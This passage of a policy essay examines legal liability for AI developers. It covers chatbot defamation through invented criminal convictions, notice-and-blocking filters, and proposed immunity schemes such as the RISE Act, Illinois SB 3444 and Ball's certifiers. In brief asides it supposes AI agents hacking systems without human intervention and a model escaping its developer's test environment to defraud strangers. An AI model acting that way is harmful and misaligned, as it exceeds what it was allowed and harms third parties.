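Retraining and unlearning are mostly irrelevant to false statements about people, because when a model invents a criminal conviction, there may be no document in the training data to remove.

Section 512 does not cover defamation, and Section 230, which usually protects websites, covers only what somebody else wrote. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that Section 230 generally does not protect AI companies, because their own programs compose the false statements. Under ordinary defamation law, a public figure has to prove "actual malice," meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. A company designing a chatbot cannot know what the chatbot will invent about a particular person, but it does know once that person complains and sends evidence. Volokh tentatively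 argues that a court could find actual malice if the company then does nothing. In practice, companies would need notice-and-blocking, meaning they would have to stop a model from producing a specified harmful output after being told of it.

Volokh described how notice and takedown might work for AI outputs in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. The company would keep a table of false assertions and check each answer against the table before showing it to the user. Volokh concedes that this would block some innocent answers and miss some false ones, but he would require only reasonable steps. He would also excuse the company from investigating real disputes, as when a chatbot accurately reports what a credible source said but the subject says the source is wrong. His main analogy is to a bookstore, which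 can be liable for selling a libelous book once somebody has told it about the libel.

The law here is less settled than the analogy to Section 512 suggests. *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* (Volokh 2021) found that courts had not decided whether someone who innocently posts a falsehood online must remove it after learning of the error. The case against a chatbot's developer may be stronger, because each answer the chatbot gives after the warning is a new statement.

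### One false conviction

Suppose Alan Pruitt, an accountant in Dayton, Ohio, asks a chatbot about himself. It replies that he went to prison in 2019 for embezzling $240,000 from a church. He has never faced a criminal charge. He sends the company a screenshot and the results of a court records search. The company agrees that the answer is false and now has to decide what to block.

If it blocks only that sentence, the next user may still read that Pruitt "served time for stealing from his congregation." If it blocks every answer that contains his name and a word for a crime, it will catch that version, but it will also suppress a news report that he helped police investigate a fraud, and the truth about another Alan Pruitt, in Tulsa, who went to prison for embezzlement.

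A better filter would use a second language model to check whether an answer accuses the Dayton accountant of a crime. That would probably work for "Tell me about Alan Pruitt, the accountant." It should also work for questions that do not name him, such as "Which Dayton accountants have criminal records?", because the filter checks the answer. It might miss a vaguer accusation, such as advice not to let him near the parish accounts "given his history."

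Even a good filter has trouble when an accountant named Alan Pruitt shares his name with a convicted embezzler in Tulsa. If someone asks whether Alan Pruitt is a convicted embezzler, without saying which one, a bare "yes" would be ruinous to the accountant even though it is true of the Tulsa man. The chatbot should say that the conviction belongs to a man in Tulsa, so the company has to correct the answer as well as block the false version. If it cannot do this reliably, the safest course is to say nothing about anyone called Alan Pruitt. That protects the accountant, but an employer considering the Tulsa man would have a good reason to ask about the conviction and would not be told.

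Some false answers will probably still get through the filter. If 100 answers a year would otherwise mention the conviction and the filter stops 95% of them, five people will still read about it, and one of them may be a client. By contrast, a host that removes a video stops everyone from viewing that copy.

The Tulsa man could also send a notice falsely claiming that the chatbot made up his conviction. Websites already receive false notices, but the user who posted the material can object. No user posted the chatbot's answer, so nobody would be told that the company had blocked it or have a right to send a counter-notice. A company that wanted to avoid trouble could grant almost every request, and few people would realize that answers were missing.

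A pending lawsuit against Google has some of the same features. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, kept inventing convictions for him after he complained. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, Google described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for "multiple convictions," and later for the murders of three women. In June 2026 an Overview allegedly placed him in prison in Butner, North Carolina. A filter that looked for the word "murder" would have missed the first and third versions. Keene has not proved these allegations, but a judge let part of his case proceed in September.

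### Too much liability or too little

In a later post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh warns that his own proposal may lead companies to limit what their systems tell users about real people, including accurate information. He also warns that the largest developers could afford insurance and lawsuits that would put a new competitor out of business. He is talking mainly about negligence claims, which private people can often bring without proving actual malice and perhaps without having sent a notice. But a duty to block would also push companies to withhold information, as the example of the two Pruitts shows.

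In *Defamation by Hallucination*, a 2023 review for the law site JOTWELL, the Harvard tort scholar John Goldberg accepts most of Volokh's legal analysis but thinks too little liability is the more reasonable fear. An applicant who can prove that an employer turned her down because of a chatbot's false claim about her has a strong case, but most victims will know much less. If the accountant hears about the false answer from a friend, he cannot find out which clients have also seen it, so he will struggle to prove that it harmed him. A prominent warning to check the chatbot's answers does not defeat a claim by itself, but Goldberg expects it to make judges more skeptical.

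Goldberg's doubts have held up fairly well. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that was indisputably false, because the user knew ChatGPT might fabricate. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* calls the grounds narrow and notes that companies which ignore repeated warnings present a harder case. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss one such case, a suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's models falsely attributed an assault conviction and other crimes to him over two years. His letters reached Google's legal department, but the opinion published by Delaware Courts notes that neither side had given the judge copies, so she did not know exactly what they said. Their contents will matter a great deal if liability depends on notice.

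### The James Madison Institute's conditions

A proposal published by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, would make notice a requirement for every such claim. Spence Purnell, a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, starts from the opposite view of Section 230. He argues in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) that chatbots mostly rework other people's information and should normally be immune. Drawing on Volokh, he would make an exception only if all of these were true:

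- the model invented the accusation and did not take it from a source
- the user did not ask for it or suggest it
- the company received a notice with the exact prompt and output and an explanation of why the statement is false
- the victim suffered concrete harm
- the company failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time

The second condition is sensible because a company should not have to pay someone who prompted its chatbot to produce a scandal. The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Google answered Starbuck by saying that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading.

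The demand for an exact prompt and output is harder to defend. It gives the company something to check, much as a web address does in a takedown notice. But the accountant may know of the accusation only because a client mentioned it, and the client may not have saved the conversation. Even if the accountant has the prompt, blocking that prompt or wording would do little good, for the reasons above. It would make more sense to require the substance of the accusation, enough detail to identify the accountant, and a saved example if he has one.

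The harm condition makes things worse for him. If he loses a client in March, learns why in April and sends a notice, a company that fixes the answer in May owes him nothing for that loss. Under ordinary negligence law he might have had a claim. Purnell thinks this is justified because it gives companies a chance to correct errors without a lawsuit, and he expects invented accusations to become rarer as models improve. That may be right, but it does not help people who are defamed before anyone sends a notice.

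### Lin and Guan's AI harbour

Another problem for copyright claims is that the company that receives the novelist's notice may not have trained the model or collected its data. Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, argue that Section 512 assumes a single passive intermediary and a stable file, and that generative AI has neither. They propose a replacement that would still offer immunity in exchange for compliance, but with duties that differ by role. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate their datasets, reduce memorization and watermark outputs. Deployers, the companies that offer a model to the public, would run filters, handle complaints and exclude users who repeatedly infringe. A new AI Division of the Copyright Office would certify and audit companies and endorse technical standards developed with industry.

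Dividing duties between deployers and developers better matches how companies build AI systems. A novelist whose book a model recites could complain to the deployer, which would filter its outputs. The developer would have a separate duty to make its next model less likely to recite the book, so the novelist would not have to rely on notices alone.

The hard part is deciding how much a developer must reduce memorization. Further reduction is always possible, and a regulator would have to choose a test that would still be meaningful for next year's models. Section 512 relied on industry to agree on standard technical measures, and the Copyright Office reported in 2020 that no measure had yet qualified. Much of the scheme also would not apply to released weights in practice, since someone running a downloaded model at home has little reason to seek certification. Large companies would seek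 it only if they faced serious liability without it. The proposal also would not help the accountant, whose complaint is not about copyright.

### The NO FAKES bill

Congress has considered a takedown system for one other kind of AI output. The NO FAKES bill, which senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A platform could avoid liability by removing a replica after a notice and using digital fingerprints to catch further copies of the same file. The Copyright Office recommended this kind of safe harbor in its 2024 report on digital replicas, to give platforms a reason to remove them promptly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the bill would extend the flaws of copyright takedowns and require filters that cannot reliably recognize parody or commentary.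 This objection is serious because hosts already often remove lawful videos. Still, a fake video on a website is a file with an address, so the platform can find and remove it. But its maker can generate another with a different fingerprint, and the victim will then have to send a new notice.

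## Immunity for developers who meet safety conditions

When a chatbot falsely says that someone was convicted of a crime or reproduces a chapter of a book, the developer can at least try to block that output after a complaint. AI systems can also contribute to an overdose, a bank hack or an epidemic, and the first complaint may arrive after the harm has occurred. Some proposals would extend the bargain behind Section 512 to these harms by making developers immune from lawsuits if they had taken certain safety measures.

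### The case for a bargain

Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center and other think tanks, makes one of the fullest arguments for such immunity in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection because people could use AI in almost any crime. Without it, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, one peculiar case at a time, and plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved even if another was more to blame. He also considers lawsuits a wasteful way to compensate people because, by his figures, victims receive only about half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

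The telephone analogy is imperfect, since a phone company does not help write the fraudster's script. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, so he wants developers to earn their immunity. For the public to gain from such an exchange, four things should be true:

1. Developers would face real liability without the immunity.
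2. The conditions reduce harm.
3. Somebody can check whether a developer has met them.
4. Victims still have someone to sue.

Section 512 does fairly well on this list. Hosts still face large copyright claims, although Cox v. Sony removed most of the threat to internet access companies. Takedowns remove infringing copies, along with some lawful videos. Compliance with a notice is easy to check, because the notice has a date and the video is either still up or not. The user who posted the video remains liable, although she may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

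AI developers' liability is harder to assess because there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage or how careful its developer must be, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules, but existing law may have gaps. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter liability, adds that courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product and that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies.

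Courts, however, have begun to hear the first injury suits against chatbot companies, some of them over suicides, and Ball himself thinks that some liability "almost certainly" exists already. A developer might accept demanding conditions to escape this uncertainty, as internet companies did in 1998. But legislators who grant immunity now cannot know how much future victims will lose.

### The RISE Act

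U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which concerns licensed professionals, such as doctors, who use AI while serving clients. If an AI error harms a client, the developer is immune from civil liability as long as it has met the bill's conditions.

Before release, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the training data, tests, performance and limitations. It must also publish a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the system prompt that users normally can't see. The developer must then maintain both documents. It may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses. The developer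 gets no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, and clients can still sue for fraud.

Anyone can check whether a developer has published these documents, but it is harder to check whether they are complete. Their effect on safety depends on what professionals can do with them. A radiologist who reads that a model misses small tumors in dense tissue can examine scans of dense tissue herself. If the model card lists only a 2% error rate, she doesn't know which scans to check.

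Under the RISE Act, the patient can still sue the doctor, much as a copyright owner can still sue the user under Section 512. But a user who posts a pirated film is liable even if she thought it was legal, while a doctor is generally liable only for falling below professional standards. If the doctor reasonably trusted a plausible recommendation from the AI, the patient may have no claim against anyone. Congress did not enact the bill by its intended start date of December 1, 2025.

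### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed a bill in February 2026 that concerns much larger disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers of "frontier models," meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. The immunity would cover "critical harms," which involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

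The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol describing how it tests for such harms and what it does about them, and must have followed the protocol before releasing the model. At release, it must also have published a report summarizing the test results. It can skip these steps for a new model if it does not foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

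The bill has no channel for notices, and none of its conditions depends on what the developer learns after release. The protocol has to describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model and respond to harm, but following that plan is not a condition of immunity. If a developer discovers a month after release that its model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, but does nothing, it has still met the publishing conditions. Victims of a later attack could sue only by showing that the developer's inaction was reckless.

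The threshold also perversely gives developers more protection when the harm is greater. If a chemical attack killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody else, the developer would face ordinary liability, but one more death would make it eligible for immunity. Ball suggests that legislators could instead limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was, for harms that include 100 or more deaths.

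SB 3444's biggest weakness is that it can leave victims with no one worth suing. A terrorist who releases a nerve agent is liable in theory but could hardly compensate 100 families. And if the model acted without meaningful human intervention, there may be no other defendant. Stanciuc quotes a related point that the law professor Gabriel Weil made to Bloomberg about AI agents that do what would be a crime for a human: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." SB 3444 would ensure that no one is liable for some of the largest harms.

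### Ball's certified developers

Both bills rely on documents that developers write, but under Ball's proposal an outside body would judge a developer's safety practices. A government commission would license private organizations that set safety and security standards. Developers could voluntarily seek certification from one of these organizations and would face an annual audit. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdrew its approval.

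This immunity is narrower than the one in SB 3444 because it covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from a developer's own test environment and defrauded strangers, the developer could still be liable. Misuse always involves another wrongdoer, though that person may be unable to pay damages. Ball also offers a weaker version in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim with good evidence to the contrary could still win. That would give developers less certainty, and Ball expects that some would decline to take part.

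### One dosing error

Suppose hospitals use an AI model to recommend drug doses for children. When a child's record gives her weight in pounds, the model sometimes reads the number as kilograms. A 44-pound (20-kilogram) child then gets a dose meant for someone who weighs 44 kilograms, more than twice what she should get. A hospital pharmacist reports the fault to the developer on day 0. The developer does nothing for two months. The fault injures one child on day 20 and another on day 45.

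Under a duty like Section 512's, the pharmacist's report would give the developer knowledge of the fault, and the developer would have to act expeditiously to stay immune. Correcting the model might take weeks, but within a day or two the developer could warn hospitals and switch off recommendations for records that list weight in pounds. That would probably have prevented both injuries. A court would be unlikely to accept 20 days of inaction over a fault that doubles children's doses. The developer would therefore lose its immunity for both children's injuries, but their families would still have to prove negligence. A child injured before day 0 would have no claim against the developer, because the developer did not yet know about the fault.

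The RISE Act gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it "discovers" a new and material failure. If it discovered the fault on day 0, the deadline is day 30. The developer remains immune for the injury on day 20, which came before the deadline, unless ignoring the report was reckless. It loses immunity for the injury on day 45, but only if its failure to update the documents caused the harm. The family would have to show, for example, that the doctor would have read the warning and checked the dose.

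The RISE Act is weaker here than it looks, for two reasons. The duty is to update the documents, so a developer that published a warning on day 29 without fixing the fault would normally be immune for the second injury too. The developer could also dispute the date of discovery. If it says it needed until day 16 to confirm the pharmacist's report, its deadline moves to day 46, and both injuries fall within the grace period.

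SB 3444 would not apply to either child's case. Two injuries are far below its threshold, and a dosing error that a doctor approves involves neither a weapon nor unsupervised criminal conduct. The developer would get no immunity, and the families could sue under ordinary negligence law, with the pharmacist's report as strong evidence. Ball's proposal would leave them in much the same position, since the hospitals did not misuse the model. The families therefore do better under these two proposals, which don't cover their case, than under the RISE Act, which was meant to cover it.

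### Harm without an earlier warning

The dosing example suits a notice system because someone spotted the fault 20 days before it hurt anyone. With an engineered epidemic, the developer might first learn of the fault from the outbreak itself. A host can limit a copyright owner's losses by removing a pirated film at any time, but a developer cannot undo an epidemic by fixing its model.

Supporters of conditional immunity can answer that the conditions should then apply before release, as most of SB 3444's do. That is reasonable, but warning signs will precede some disasters, such as a user nearly getting a dangerous recipe out of the model. A statute could also make immunity depend on how the developer responds to such warnings.

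They can also point out that lawsuits are poor protection against catastrophe. If a developer with $200 billion in assets causes $2 trillion in damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the prospect of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful. This is a good argument for safety rules that apply whether or not anyone sues, but not for immunity, which would remove even the inadequate incentive the developer has.

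### Who sets the standard

SB 3444 requires a protocol to include risk thresholds but does not set their levels. A developer could choose thresholds so high that none of its models would ever reach one, and still qualify for immunity by following the protocol. Cox also wrote its own repeat-infringer policy, but Section 512 specifies what such a policy must do.

The bill does offer two routes that involve outsiders. A developer with a similar protocol can agree to follow the safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or sign an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models. The European route uses a standard that the developer did not write by itself. The federal route requires testing, but the model does not have to pass. The RISE Act has a related weakness, because it measures a model card against those of "industry peers." If every company discloses little, a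 developer can disclose little and still comply.

The best argument for letting developers write the standards is that they know the most about their models and that any rule in a statute would soon be out of date. Ball's certifiers are meant to combine expertise with independence, but developers might choose the most lenient one. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would strip immunity from every company it had certified, so careful companies would avoid such a certifier. If the three largest developers all used the same certifier, though, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and a government might hesitate to do that over one company's failure.

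### The incentive not to look

A developer that tests its model after release may find faults that it has to disclose or fix. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on developers to discover those risks.

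Ramakrishnan writes about tort liability in general, but the problem is easy to see in the RISE Act. Its 30-day clock starts when the developer discovers a failure, so a company that stops looking for failures may never start it. The exclusion for recklessness would apply to some of these companies. Willful blindness might apply to a few more, but it requires the company to suspect a particular fact, and a company that has only cut its testing budget may not suspect one.

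Supporters of immunity could use Ramakrishnan's argument too, since a developer that nobody can sue has less to fear from its own findings. That would be partly true under SB 3444, but the bill gives the developer no reason to act on what it finds after release, except the risk that a court will later call its inaction reckless. A better statute would require continued testing as a condition of immunity and count the deadline from the day a credible report arrives, whether or not the developer has confirmed it. In the dosing example, the deadline would then be day 30, though 30 days would still be too long.

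Ramakrishnan's own solution is to regulate developers before any harm occurs, with government or independent experts checking how they investigate and reduce risks. He would also keep negligence as the main basis for lawsuits but make it easier to use. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would partly answer an objection from the Future of Life Institute, which says victims can't prove negligence when they can't get the evidence from inside the developer's labs.

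### The dispute in Illinois

OpenAI supported SB 3444. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic came out against the bill in April 2026, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." It backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain injuries to children.

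Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible." OpenAI later rejected the immunity clause.

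The bill never reached a vote. The Senate extended its committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026). That same month the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

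Illinois's new law makes safety measures compulsory instead of offering immunity for them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

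The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of a year's sales, so the fines alone may not deter it much. Victims cannot sue over a violation of the act itself, but developers are not immune, because victims can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a damning audit might help them prove it.

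### The CLAIM Act draft

Some recent proposals in Congress would increase developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

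On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

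A discussion draft invites comments before a member introduces a bill, and this one may never become law. If it did, a safe harbor would become much more valuable to developers. A careful developer already has a defense under negligence law, so it gains little from meeting an immunity's conditions beyond greater certainty and lower legal costs. It would have no such defense under strict liability, so Congress could demand much more than a published protocol in return for immunity.
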